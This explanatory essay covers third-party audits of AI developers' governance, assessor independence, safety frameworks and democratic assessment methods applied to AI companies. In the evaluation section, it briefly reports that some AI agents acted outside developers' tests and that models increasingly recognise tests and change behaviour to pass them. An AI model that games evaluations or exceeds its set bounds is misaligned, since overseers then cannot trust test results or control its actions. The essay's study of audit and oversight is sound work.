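# Third-party audits of AI developers' governance and the independence of assessors

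## What an audit of an AI developer is

An audit is a structured check of a claim or practice against stated criteria, reported to the people who rely on the result. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit food producers. An AI developer is a company that trains AI models or greatly extends what existing models can do. Its auditor checks what the company says about safety and how it makes decisions that affect safety.

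Outsiders have two main ways of judging how an AI developer governs itself. In the first, which comes from the assessment of democracies, assessors ask many questions about an institution, and citizens or other people it affects give the scores. In the second, an expert third party goes inside the company and checks whether it follows its safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Both methods are difficult because the company holds most of the evidence and can often decide who sees it. An assessor who needs the company's consent, information and goodwill may still reach the right conclusions, but readers need some reason to trust those conclusions.

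The question became pressing in 2026. In January Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), arguing that AI companies should not assess themselves, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Over the following months AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted outside the tests that several developers had set for them. Anthropic and OpenAI promised more work with outside evaluators, and some US states began to write audit requirements into law. On 29 September President Trump met leaders of AI companies and unveiled a document signed by executives of six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It includes a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor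 or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge allows either, although auditors and evaluators do different work.

### The elements of an audit

The usual definitions of an audit come from international standards bodies. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines it as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements must be set before the audit starts so that the auditor knows which information to look for. They can come from a law or an industry standard, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) also allow them to come from an organisation's own policies. This last option is the most relevant to AI developers, who have so far written most of their own rules.

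*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the general idea of an audit to companies whose models are no more than a year behind the best available. Auditors do both verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems, or of the organisations that run them, and comparing those properties with relevant standards. Both require what the paper calls deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper uses "assessment" for any work of either kind, rigorous or informal. Its definitions are useful, but its case for more auditing comes partly from people who would do it, since several contributors work at organisations that assess AI developers, such as METR and Apollo Research.

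*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly than Brundage and colleagues do, for a somewhat punitive check of an AI system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. It uses "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind the outcomes and aims at improvement, so much of what Brundage and colleagues describe would count as assurance. The wider sense of "audit" suits the subject better here, since a company's governance consists almost entirely of process. Mökander (2023) points out in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* that without a shared understanding of the term, a claim that a system "has been audited" is hard to check and may give a false sense of security.

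### One claim and five kinds of work

Suppose a developer announces, "we did not release this model until its safety checks were passed". This claim is about past events, so it falls under what ISO/IEC call verification. It implies that the company had checks and knew what would count as passing them, that the model passed, and that the release came later. It leaves out who decided that the model had passed, which may be the most important part.

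In a model evaluation, evaluators give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They could establish how that version of the model performs on those tests on that day. If a released model readily helped with a cyberattack that the company's checks were supposed to rule out, evaluators would have good reason to doubt the checks or the claim that the model passed them. They still wouldn't know whether the company ran the checks before release, or at all. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them.

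**Rating.** A rater scores several companies on the same indicators so that readers can compare them. Raters usually work from public evidence. They could establish whether a company has a published rule against releasing unchecked models, whether it has published test results, and whether its rivals have done better. They might also notice that the company published its safety report three weeks after releasing the model, though it could still have tested the model before release. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding.

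An auditor breaks the claim into parts and asks for the records behind each one. Brundage and colleagues list the types of records that a developer could open to an auditor, many of which closely fit this claim. The table pairs some of them with what the claim implies.

| What the claim implies | Records that could test it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the checks and pass marks in advance | Process documents, with their earlier versions | Someone lowered a pass mark after seeing the results |
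| The model met every pass mark | Test logs, scoring rubrics, full results | A failed run that the summary omits |
| The model tested was the model released | Histories of saved model versions | Further training after the last test |
| Someone with authority accepted the results | Approval emails, decision logs, board minutes | A sign-off by a person whom the rules do not empower |
| Release came afterwards | System logs, request tickets | Customers had access before the sign-off |

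Interviews with staff help show how the process worked in practice, which may have been worse than the documents suggest. A signed statement from management is also evidence, but it is weak here because it only repeats the claim being audited. It is harder to establish that the evidence is complete. An auditor who sees ten passed checks still needs grounds for believing that there were not twelve, with two left out. The confidence an audit's conclusion deserves therefore depends on the auditor's access and method, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to express that confidence.

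Even a thorough audit of this claim might not show whether the checks were any good, because the claim would be true even if the company had run and passed only one trivial test. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge developers against outside standards and good practice as well as against their own statements.

In **certification**, a third party formally states that something meets specified requirements. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former international association of accreditation bodies, gives mostly management systems as examples, such as the ISO/IEC 27001 programme for information security. A certifier of management systems would probably attest that the developer has a release process with safety checks. The certificate would cover whether the developer followed that process for a particular model only if its scope included the model.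 The certifier's statement is also not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, as the standard wording in Gaia-X's *Attestation* makes clear. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

**Investigation.** An investigator reconstructs what happened when something has gone wrong or someone suspects it has. If a whistleblower alleged that executives had overruled a failed check, an investigator would ask who knew of the failure, who gave the order and what they told the public. Regulators, courts and legislatures can sometimes compel documents and testimony, which few auditors can do. An investigator with those powers may settle such a claim more firmly than anyone else on this list. But an investigation covers one episode and usually begins after the damage is done. An outside investigator invited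 by the company has no such powers and depends on what the company will show.

### Who assesses, and who relies on the result

Standards bodies classify assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a first-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the object of assessment or is itself the object. An example is a developer's own safety team confirming that the checks came before release. The assessment is still first-party if the developer hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, so many reviews described as "external" are first-party. A second-party assessor has an interest as a user, such as a hospital group that wants to examine the developer's release records before it buys. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

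Sources disagree about where second-party audits end and third-party audits begin. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they have a user interest, while ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party work. Kim and colleagues call an assessor third-party if he or she is external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. The stricter ISO/IEC test is better for a claim that strangers are supposed to believe. But ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and an assessor can have that freedom on paper and still need the audited company's money or its permission to enter the building.

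Any audit involves three roles. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, guidance from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes them for assurance work in general:

- The *audited company* is responsible for the matter under examination. Here that is the developer that made the claim about its checks.
- The *assessor* gathers evidence and reports a conclusion.
- The *people who rely on the result* are those whom the company's activities affect. For an AI developer they include business customers, insurers, investors, legislators and members of the public who never agreed to anything.

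The developer, the people who rely on the result, or both may hire the assessor. Whoever hires the assessor agrees the scope of the work and the form of the report with them, so a developer that commissions its own audit can ask for an opinion on the checks for one model and leave out the rest. The guidance requires assessors to demonstrate their independence whoever hires them.

Publishing an audit report complicates matters because anyone can then read it, including people who do not know what the auditor agreed to examine. ICAEW's guidance allows an assessor hired by the company to accept work for unidentified readers only if a typical reader is identifiable, since otherwise the assessor may be unable to judge which criteria are suitable. It is not obvious who the typical reader of an AI audit would be. An insurer wants to know how likely a claim is, while a parent may want to know whether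 a chatbot is safe for a fourteen-year-old. Accountants have long faced a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap. The public believes that an audit guarantees things the auditor has not undertaken to find out, such as the absence of fraud.

### Governance and the safety framework

The running example began with a model, but most of the records that could test it concern people, which is why a developer is audited as an organisation. In a conversation on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss AVERI's case for moving scrutiny from single models to the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component in isolation and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

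A company's governance determines who decides what, under which rules and checks, and who is accountable for the results. An AI developer's governance has several parts that an auditor can examine.

The board oversees the executives, and its minutes should show whether directors saw the safety results before a launch or only afterwards. A named person or committee needs the power to block a release. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date, so an auditor would want to know whether anyone has ever used that power. Escalation is how an engineer's concern reaches the people who decide. Incident response covers who can shut a system down after a failure, who investigates, and whom the company must tell.

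Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff, is easy to overlook. A model can do harm without reaching a customer, for instance if it acts on the company's own computer systems. A developer could also let its engineers use an unchecked model for two months and still truthfully say that it had not "released" the model. An auditor of the running claim would first have to settle what "released" covers.

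Brundage and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a complement to auditing. They reason that a company is less likely to make misleading statements if its employees can safely report them to the authorities. The protection also helps auditors more directly, since they learn little from interviewing employees who are afraid to speak.

A safety framework is the document in which a developer puts some of this in writing. It typically sets out the dangers the company tests for, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, the safeguards required at that level, and who decides whether they are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and defines a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a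 model at Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, who decide.

A framework of this sort lets an auditor assess the claim that a model passed its safety checks by looking at particular tests, thresholds and a particular group's advice. A third party that does this is carrying out a compliance review. Because the developer writes the criteria and can change them, the reviewer needs the version in force on the day of release and the company's reasons for any change made shortly before then.

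## How democratic assessment judges a state

Democratic assessment is a question-by-question judgement of how far people control the institution that governs them, and how far it treats them as equals. Much of the method comes from the Democratic Audit, a British research project that published its first full volume in 1996. A charitable trust set it up out of concern for political freedom under the Thatcher governments. Its founder, the Liberal Democrat peer Trevor Smith, later explained that the government was auditing practically everything else, so the trust thought it should audit democracy. Stuart Weir, a former magazine editor, became its director, and the political theorist David Beetham its associate director.

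International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm that supports democracy, then built the State of Democracy framework, a version for use in any country. Beetham, Bracking and colleagues (2002) set it out in the *International IDEA Handbook on Democracy Assessment*. Beetham, Carvalho and colleagues (2008) revised it in *Assessing the Quality of Democracy* after teams had tried it in some 20 countries, from Mongolia to Italy.

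### From two principles to ninety questions

Beetham (1997), in *Linking Democracy and Human Rights*, starts from the assumption that every citizen should have an equal say in public affairs. This leads to the principles of popular control over public decisions and the people who make them, and political equality among citizens in exercising that control. On this view, a decision is democratic to the extent that all members of a group can influence it as equals. The definition fits any group that makes binding rules, so it could be applied to AI companies.

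Members of a village or small workplace can control decisions directly by speaking and voting. A country needs representatives, so an assessor asks how well citizens control them and whether some citizens have more control than others. Beetham and colleagues see no need for a separate principle of liberty, because people who cannot speak freely or organise cannot control their representatives.

The two principles are too general to use for assessment, so the framework derives seven "mediating values" from them: participation, authorisation, representation, accountability, transparency, responsiveness and solidarity. Each value has requirements, and each requirement is matched with institutions that usually meet it. Accountability, for example, requires clear lines of legal, financial and political responsibility, which a country may secure through independent auditors and a parliament with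 strong powers of scrutiny. Accountability is easy to confuse with responsiveness. A minister who consults farmers before drafting a water law is being responsive. She is accountable if she has to explain herself to parliament, and might lose her job, when the wells run dry.

Because the assessment starts from values, an institution gets no credit just for existing. A parliament that never stops a minister from doing anything would do badly on accountability.

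The questions fall under four "pillars". Landman, Beetham and colleagues (2008) count 90 search questions, 15 overarching and 75 specific, in a shorter overview also called *Assessing the Quality of Democracy*.

| Pillar | What it covers | Overarching questions | Specific questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship, law and rights | Nationality, access to justice, civil and political rights, economic and social rights | 4 | 22 |
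| Representative and accountable government | Elections, parties, government, parliament, control of army and police, integrity in office | 6 | 34 |
| Civil society and popular participation | Media, political participation, decentralisation | 3 | 12 |
| Democracy beyond the state | Foreign influence on the country, and the country's influence abroad | 2 | 7 |

Almost all the specific questions are about degree, such as how far, how free or how equal something is. A more positive answer always means more democracy. The format also lets assessors report that two good things conflict. For example, an electoral system may produce a parliament that closely mirrors public opinion but is hard for voters to hold to account.

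Many political scientists would dispute the list's questions about food, housing and health, because they think democracy concerns how a country makes decisions. Beetham and colleagues reply that people must be alive and have some resources before they can use their political rights, and that people judge a democracy by whether it gives them a decent life. The first reply is stronger, because an authoritarian government can also supply clean water, so the supply alone is weak evidence of who controls the government. International IDEA's *Developing Democracy* concedes that democracy is an "essentially contested" concept whose full content people will probably never agree on.

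### Evidence and standards

For each specific question, the framework gives the assessors a list of things to look for, along with likely sources and possible standards. One question is how effectively and equally a country protects several freedoms, including freedom of assembly. To assess freedom of assembly, the assessors start with the law, checking what the constitution guarantees and which restrictions it allows. Next they look at practice, including who has the discretion to apply the restrictions. Then they collect figures on meetings that the authorities banned or broke up, and on deaths and injuries, and compare these with the number of meetings that went ahead peacefully.

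The assessment includes the second and third steps because many countries have excellent rights on paper. Beetham ends his discussion of civil and political rights in *The Quality of Democracy* with a similar reservation about purely institutional indicators.

Assessors need a standard to judge what a figure shows. Suppose the police in some country refused 12 of 200 applications to hold a march last year. If they refused 90 under the previous regime, the country has improved a great deal, but it looks worse if a neighbouring country refused two. If all 12 applications came from the same opposition party, the country may be breaching a treaty it has signed, whatever the total. Beetham and colleagues list five possible standards: the country's past, popular expectations, the government's own targets, comparable countries and international norms. They leave the choice to the assessors.

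The freedom to choose a standard is useful, but it's also a weakness. Governments have an interest in setting themselves easy targets, and people who have lived under bad government may expect very little. A team that wanted a flattering result could choose a standard that would produce one. The guide advises discussing the options at the outset and combining a point in the past, which shows progress, with a target the country has yet to reach. This makes a convenient choice easier to spot, but the framework has no rule against one.

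### The draft, the workshop and the report

An assessment begins with a steering group, which raises the money and oversees the work. It brings in a wider body of people from across society to discuss the assessment's purpose, priorities and standards. Some teams cover every question, while others take a few sections at a time, as the team in the Philippines did. That team depended on donors whose interests changed, and some sections, such as civilian control of the military, were politically sensitive.

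The core team is usually small. Beetham and colleagues estimate that three or four experts with research assistance need at least six months for a preliminary assessment covering the whole framework, even with existing data. The team sorts the evidence by question and looks for gaps and contradictions. The guide warns assessors against deciding on an answer before seeing the evidence, since they would then tend to collect whatever supported it. The draft answer to each question is a short judgement followed by the evidence.

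The team then takes the draft to a national workshop, where people outside the team can challenge it. About 45 people attended the one in Nairobi in June 2000, including members of parliament, lawyers, academics and charity representatives. Njuguna Ng'ethe, the principal investigator of the Kenyan assessment, questioned the framework itself there, asking whether an ordinary citizen would have come up with the same list of democratic concerns. According to the guide, comments at such workshops often led to significant revisions.

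The final report should identify priorities for reform but leave detailed proposals to separate, later work. For instance, a team may say that an electoral system has democratic defects without recommending a replacement, because readers who dislike the replacement might dismiss the whole assessment.

### Why the assessors are citizens

The framework reserves the assessment for citizens and other residents of the country. Beetham and colleagues give two main reasons. Residents know from experience how the country's history and culture shape its approach to democracy, which an outsider could easily misread. Residents also have to live with the result, and Beetham and colleagues believe that reform lasts only when the people affected have judged the faults for themselves. Both reasons reflect a dislike of foreigners who judge other countries "from a position of presumed superiority".

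The first reason is about accuracy and the second about legitimacy, and they can support different arrangements. A foreign scholar of electoral law may understand a country's voting rules better than most of its voters do. The framework therefore lets outside experts advise but leaves the judgement to residents.

The word "citizens" can also mislead readers about who does the assessing. The assessors are mostly academics, lawyers, journalists and researchers who live in the country, and the guide's comparison of methods calls them "in-country experts". Dino Djipa, who directed the research for the assessment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, complained that nobody there had made a systematic effort to learn from ordinary citizens. Other teams did more to consult the public. The South Asian study surveyed people in five countries, and the Irish team commissioned a poll on what mattered most in a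 democracy. In that poll, 38 per cent chose a more equal society and only 10 per cent chose voting for a government in elections, whereas a panel of constitutional lawyers would probably have ranked voting above equality.

An obvious objection is that the assessors select themselves. The process starts, in the guide's words, with "a group of people committed to the idea of a democracy assessment", and such people often have their own political views. Weir founded Charter 88, a campaign for democratic reform in Britain, before he directed the Democratic Audit. Suhas Palshikar, one of the leaders of the South Asian study, found that the activists in its discussions were so hostile to the establishment that their assessment differed sharply from general public sentiment.

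Beetham and colleagues expect assessments to be accused of bias and propose both professional and political safeguards. The professional safeguards are good data, checked sources and assessors with a reputation for objectivity. For political protection, they propose a consultative body that includes different parties, ethnic groups and both sexes, with public involvement from the beginning. These measures should catch the cruder forms of bias, but the organisers choose whom to consult, and people who come to a workshop on democracy are unlikely to be typical. Random-sample surveys guard better against unrepresentative participants, but they are expensive, and many people have no settled opinion on matters such as parliamentary oversight of spending.

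### Why there is no total and no ranking

The framework does not give countries an overall score or rank them. A country can be strong on elections and weak on access to justice, and a reformer needs to know how it does in each area. Comparable figures are also scarce, since countries collect data in different ways. The main purpose is to start a domestic debate about what to improve, and a ranking might easily shift that debate to why neighbouring countries ranked higher.

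Assessors have still used numerical scores. For Mongolia, five national experts scored the findings from 1 (least democratic) to 5 (most democratic). Under the first pillar, their scores averaged 4.0 for nationhood and citizenship, 3.0 for the rule of law, 2.2 for civil and political rights and 2.6 for economic and social rights. The published table also gives the average of these four figures, 2.95. A reader who saw only that average would think Mongolia was middling in all four areas and miss the low score for civil and political rights, the most worrying result in the table. The average also treats the four areas as equally important without requiring anyone to justify that weighting.

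The scales are vague. A questionnaire that comes with the framework offers five boxes, from "very high" to "very low", and the middle one, "middling or ambiguous", combines two different answers. It covers both a court system of moderate quality everywhere (middling) and one that is excellent in the capital but absent in the mountains (ambiguous). The questionnaire also gives little help in telling "high" from "very high", so two careful assessors could agree on every fact and still tick different boxes.

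The framework's boxes were never meant to matter much. The guide recommends the questionnaire for training and education, and the assessment itself consists of written judgements with evidence that readers can check. This answers the objection for a reader in Ulaanbaatar who has time to go through the report, but the report gives little help to somebody who wants to know whether Mongolia is more democratic than Latvia.

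### The Dutch assessment of 2006

The Dutch government carried out its own assessment after radicals murdered the politician Pim Fortuyn and the film-maker Theo van Gogh, other public figures received threats, and voters rejected the proposed European Union constitution in a 2005 referendum. Maarten Prinsen, a senior official at the Interior Ministry, wanted a comprehensive overview of the country's democracy.

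He described the work with some candour to Beetham and colleagues. The team was small and made up of students, trainees and one "left-over" civil servant who had no other work and had asked to join. Research institutes supplied data, and civil servants commented on legislation and how it worked in practice. The secret service sent 35 comments, although it was one of the bodies being assessed, since the framework covers how publicly accountable the security services are. Its comments may have corrected errors, softened criticism or both. The team held no workshop on the draft because Prinsen thought the subject too large for one. After some internal debate, it gave the report to two ministers.

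In December 2006 the ministers announced that the Netherlands generally upheld democratic values and that its democracy was strong by international standards. They identified eight weak points for debate, including the integration of the "new Dutch", threats to free expression, the uncertain role of political parties, the shift of power to bodies outside democratic control, and falling confidence in politicians. The report supported the last of these with survey figures. In 1992, 46 per cent of respondents agreed that people like them had no influence whatever on what the government did; by 2004 the figure was 54 per cent.

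The report got far more attention than most. The ministry sent it to 250 non-governmental organisations, and the queen devoted part of her Christmas address to one of the eight points, violence and threats against politicians and opinion leaders. The government held public debates, including one on citizenship and integration that drew more than 200 people, and then a conference for over 550. In 2007 a new government announced a charter for responsible citizenship, technical changes to the constitution and a pledge to make government less complex. Judging by its title, the charter concerns how citizens should behave, while the framework is mainly about how citizens control the government. It's hard to tell how much the assessment contributed, since the murders and the referendum would have put pressure on any Dutch government to act.

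The framework's designers at first thought that governments should not run assessments of themselves, because they expected such assessments to favour the executive. They changed their minds after the Dutch and Mongolian cases, which seemed to them to have gone ahead without inappropriate interference. Their evidence comes largely from insiders. Prinsen reported no constraints on his work, but he had been a civil servant for more than 21 years. Todd Landman, who praised the Mongolian government's openness, had taken part in the assessment there and co-wrote the guide. The guide also records that Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe set up an official survey of democratic aspirations to push aside a popular initiative, and that Mugabe then rejected the survey's conclusions.

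The best argument for government involvement is that somebody may act on the result. An independent team in Ireland sent a 650-page report to all 166 members of parliament and feared that it would be ignored. Beetham and colleagues accept government sponsorship on condition that the assessors decide which aspects, criteria and standards to use. The Dutch team may well have had that freedom, but ministers chose the eight points that the public heard most about.

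### How V-Dem combines expert judgements

Expert-coded indices are the main alternative for people who want to compare countries. Researchers write a question with a fixed set of answers, ask specialists to choose one for each country and year, and combine the choices into a published figure. The most elaborate example is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. For recent years, V-Dem normally seeks at least five coders for each question about a country, many of whom come from that country or live there. V-Dem keeps their names confidential, which protects coders in dictatorships but prevents readers from checking their connections.

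V-Dem describes each answer in words, so a coder has more to go on than "high" or "low". Coders still read the descriptions differently, and some are more careful than others. V-Dem therefore uses a statistical model that treats the real level of, say, freedom of assembly as something nobody observes directly. Each coder sees that level with some error, and then turns the impression into a score by means of personal cut-off points:

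- perceived level = real level + the coder's error
- score = the category whose cut-off points enclose the perceived level

The model estimates the real levels, each coder's cut-off points (strictness) and the typical size of each coder's errors (reliability) all at once.

In an invented example, three coders score freedom of assembly from 0 to 4. The real level lies on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model has estimated what each coder means by each score.

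| Score given | Coder A (lenient) | Coder B | Coder C (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 60 | above 80 | above 90 |
| 3 | 40–60 | 60–80 | 75–90 |
| 2 | 25–40 | 40–60 | 60–75 |
| 1 | 10–25 | 20–40 | 40–60 |
| 0 | below 10 | below 20 | below 40 |

The coders give a country called Northland 4, 3 and 2. A level between 60 and 75 would explain all three scores, despite the apparent disagreement. They give Southland 3, 2 and 1, which fits a level between 40 and 60. If A had never scored Northland and C had never scored Southland, both countries would have a simple average of 2.5 and look equally free, but only because different coders scored them. Taking the cut-off points into account would still place Northland between 60 and 75 and Southland between 40 and 60.

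Real coders also make mistakes, so the model uses probabilities instead of hard limits like these. If A had given Northland a 2, no single level would fit all three scores. The estimate would then move down, but only a little if A's past scores had often been erratic, and further if they had been reliable. V-Dem publishes a range around each estimate, which by default covers about 68 per cent of the probability. Sharp disagreement between reliable coders widens that range. When the ranges for two countries overlap heavily, a reader has little reason to put one above the other, even if their ranks differ.

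The model can estimate how strict each coder is only if coders have scored some of the same things. If C had scored only one country and nobody else had scored it, C's low marks could mean either that C is strict or that the government is harsh. V-Dem therefore asks some coders to score additional countries, and has many coders score the same short descriptions of imaginary countries.

Overlap between coders cannot reveal a mistake they all share. If every coder reads the same gloomy newspapers and marks every country a little lower than last year, the model will show a decline in democracy. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in 2024. They looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of the worldwide decline that expert-coded indices showed over the previous decade. Researchers from V-Dem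 replied that these signs also depend on judgement and miss much of what matters, and that they saw little evidence of coders growing more pessimistic. They have a point about election results, because a government can harass journalists for years and still lose an election. Little and Meng argued that the evidence for a decline rests heavily on the coders, but they did not claim to have ruled one out.

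Supporters of citizen assessment have a different complaint about indices. Beetham and colleagues say that Transparency International's corruption index relies too much on small samples of Western business executives. Peter deSouza, who worked on the South Asian study, thinks that indices which concentrate on institutions leave out citizens' experience of dealing with the state. He would measure such things as how long people wait for a pension they are owed, or whether an official wants a bribe first. V-Dem's use of local coders weakens the charge that outsiders are doing the judging, but a professor in the capital may still know little about how long people wait for their pensions.

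Citizen assessors could in principle use V-Dem's model and keep their own questions, but the model needs overlap between the countries that different assessors score. The five Mongolian experts all scored Mongolia, so one could find out which of them was stricter than the others. To show whether all five were strict by Latvian standards, they would also have to score Latvia, although they were chosen for their knowledge of Mongolia, or at least score some of the same imaginary countries as the Latvians.

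## Democratic assessment applied to AI developers

International IDEA's questions cover parliaments, courts and elections, which AI developers do not have, so researchers have built new tools for judging developers by democratic criteria. The most complete is the Democracy Levels framework, which assessors can use to determine how much of a decision a company has handed to the public and how well the public's participation works.

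*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) calls a process democratic if its participants are, in some sense, equals at an essential stage. Elections qualify, as do citizens' assemblies whose members are chosen by lot. A "unilateral authority" is a body that can decide without anyone else's approval. Within the law, most AI developers have this authority over most of what they do.

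### Five roles and six levels

The framework divides decision-making into five roles: informing the decision, specifying what it will say, making it binding, initiating the process, and setting the rules for the process. Each level above zero moves one more role from the company to a democratic process. The table follows Ovadya and colleagues' example, a set of rules on how an AI system may try to persuade people.

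| Level | Role that moves | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them |
| 1 | Informing | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
| 2 | Specifying | The public writes the rules, and the company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binding | The company must adopt the public's rules unless an agreed check finds them unworkable |
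| 4 | Initiating | A condition set in advance, such as the planned release of a new model, starts a binding process automatically |
| 5 | Setting the rules | A system of checks and balances, no longer under the company's control, decides when and how such processes take place |

At Level 1, the company has made no promise, so nobody can show that it broke one. At Level 2, it has fixed its grounds for refusal in advance, so an auditor can check an actual refusal against them. At Level 3, the company must obey the answer but can still avoid an awkward question by not asking it, a choice it loses at Level 4.

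A level describes one area of decisions, not a whole company. A developer could be at Level 4 for the document that sets out how its models should behave, at Level 2 for releases and at Level 0 for everything else. It could also make a result binding for a limited period, such as two years. Any claim about a company's level needs a list of the decisions that stayed at Level 0. Otherwise a developer could advertise itself as "Level 4" after handing over control of one minor area.

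### Thirteen dimensions of quality

Because a company can also bind itself to a badly made decision, Ovadya and colleagues add 13 dimensions, in three groups, for judging whether a process deserves its power.

Six dimensions concern the quality of the process. Assessors ask whether the participants represent the relevant population, have the information they need, deliberate properly, and produce a result specific enough to act on. They also ask whether the process could withstand low turnout or manipulation, and whether outsiders can understand and verify what happened. Three more dimensions concern delegation: whether the company has built the process into its operations, whether it can bind itself technically and legally, and whether it has committed itself to the result. The last four concern trust: the public's awareness of the process, its willingness to take part, its acceptance of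 the result, and the presence of watchdogs strong enough to make the company keep its commitments.

An assessor records all this on a "Democratic System Card". For each dimension, the assessor describes how the process works and answers guiding questions, most of which begin "to what extent". The assessor then judges the highest level of power that the process can be trusted with in its context. Much like International IDEA's framework, the card has no marks or total. The design doesn't specify who fills in the card, so either a company or its critics can do it.

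One of the paper's sample cards shows why assessors need both the levels and the dimensions. It describes an imaginary British assembly on AI persuasion, in which 100 people chosen by lot deliberate for 60 hours with help from experts. The process scores well on most points, but the government promises only to respond publicly to the recommendations. The paper's definitions therefore place the assembly at Level 1, the same level as a much hastier consultation.

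Some of the authors have an interest in the spread of such processes. Two worked at Meta's AI research laboratory, one at Remesh, whose platform gathers opinions from large groups, and one at the newDemocracy Foundation. Even so, their ratings of real companies are fairly unflattering.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. It recruited about 1,000 people, roughly representative of the US public, to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. The company removed duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the principles when training a model it released.

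The five roles can be checked one at a time:

- *Informing.* The public did this, since its principles shaped a model.
- *Specifying.* The participants came close, because they wrote principles and not just general wishes. But Anthropic had not fixed beforehand how it would merge, reword or reject them.
- *Making it binding.* Anthropic had made no binding commitment to adopt the outcome.
- *Initiating.* Anthropic chose to hold the exercise, and no event would have obliged it to hold another.
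- *Setting the rules.* This stayed with Anthropic too.

Ovadya and colleagues conclude that the experiment was "arguably" a move from Level 0 to Level 1. It could have reached Level 2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could refuse them. The same process would have reached Level 3 if Anthropic had made a binding commitment to adopt the outcome. They don't apply the higher levels to the experiment, but their definitions suggest the next steps. For Level 4, Anthropic could promise a new round whenever it rewrote its models' principles. For Level 5, it would have to give up control over what triggers a round and how the rounds are designed.

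Level 2 would probably have taken little work, since it needed little more than a page of editing rules. With those rules, an outsider could have compared the public's text with the training text and asked about each difference. The later levels are harder for the company, because it might have to train a product on principles its own staff thought mistaken.

The results on the quality dimensions are mixed. The sample represented people in the United States well but no one elsewhere, although people in other countries also use Anthropic's models. Voting on short statements also gives people less chance to change their minds than 60 hours of discussion would.

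Meta's experiments show that a process's level in the framework can differ from how well it represents the public. Its Community Forums on AI aim for representative participants, but they only inform the company's decisions, so they are at Level 1. Its Oversight Board makes regular binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues place at Level 4, while its advice on general policy is at Level 1. However, the board was not designed to represent the public. It seems odd to give such a high democratic level to a body that might not count as democratic at all, and the number alone would mislead readers.

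### The AI Pluralism Index

The Democracy Levels describe one process, while the index in *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) scores whole organisations from 0 to 1. The index measures "AI pluralism", the degree to which affected people can shape a system's objectives, data practices, safeguards and deployment. The score is the average of four equally weighted pillars: participatory governance, inclusivity and diversity, transparency, and accountability.

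A project team, rather than affected people, codes each indicator from public documents and outside evaluations, with expert interviews as background. Anyone can challenge a code online, and a panel settles disputes. The team gives credit only for practices that leave a public trace, so a feedback button does not count, but a consultation does if the company published what people said and what it did in response. Private assurances and documents behind a login earn no credit. This makes the index unusually independent of the companies' goodwill, but it misses whatever they do in private.

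Missing evidence is the main difficulty, so the index calculates each pillar's score in three ways. Suppose a pillar has ten indicators and the team finds evidence on four, which score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average of those four is 0.5. The pillar scores 0.2 if the six unknowns count as zero and 0.8 if they count as one, so the true score lies between those two figures. Mushkani calls the proportion of indicators with evidence "coverage", which here is 40 per cent.

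The pilot covers evidence gathered up to September 2025. These are its known-only scores:

| Organisation | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.32 | about 40% |
| Anthropic | 0.20 | about 28% |
| Stability AI, Mistral AI, Google DeepMind | 0.15–0.17 | 15–40% across the whole cohort, with a median near 18% |
| Meta, Alibaba Cloud, EleutherAI, BigScience, UNICEF Office of Innovation, Climate TRACE | about 0.14 | as above |
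| VinAI | 0.12 | as above |

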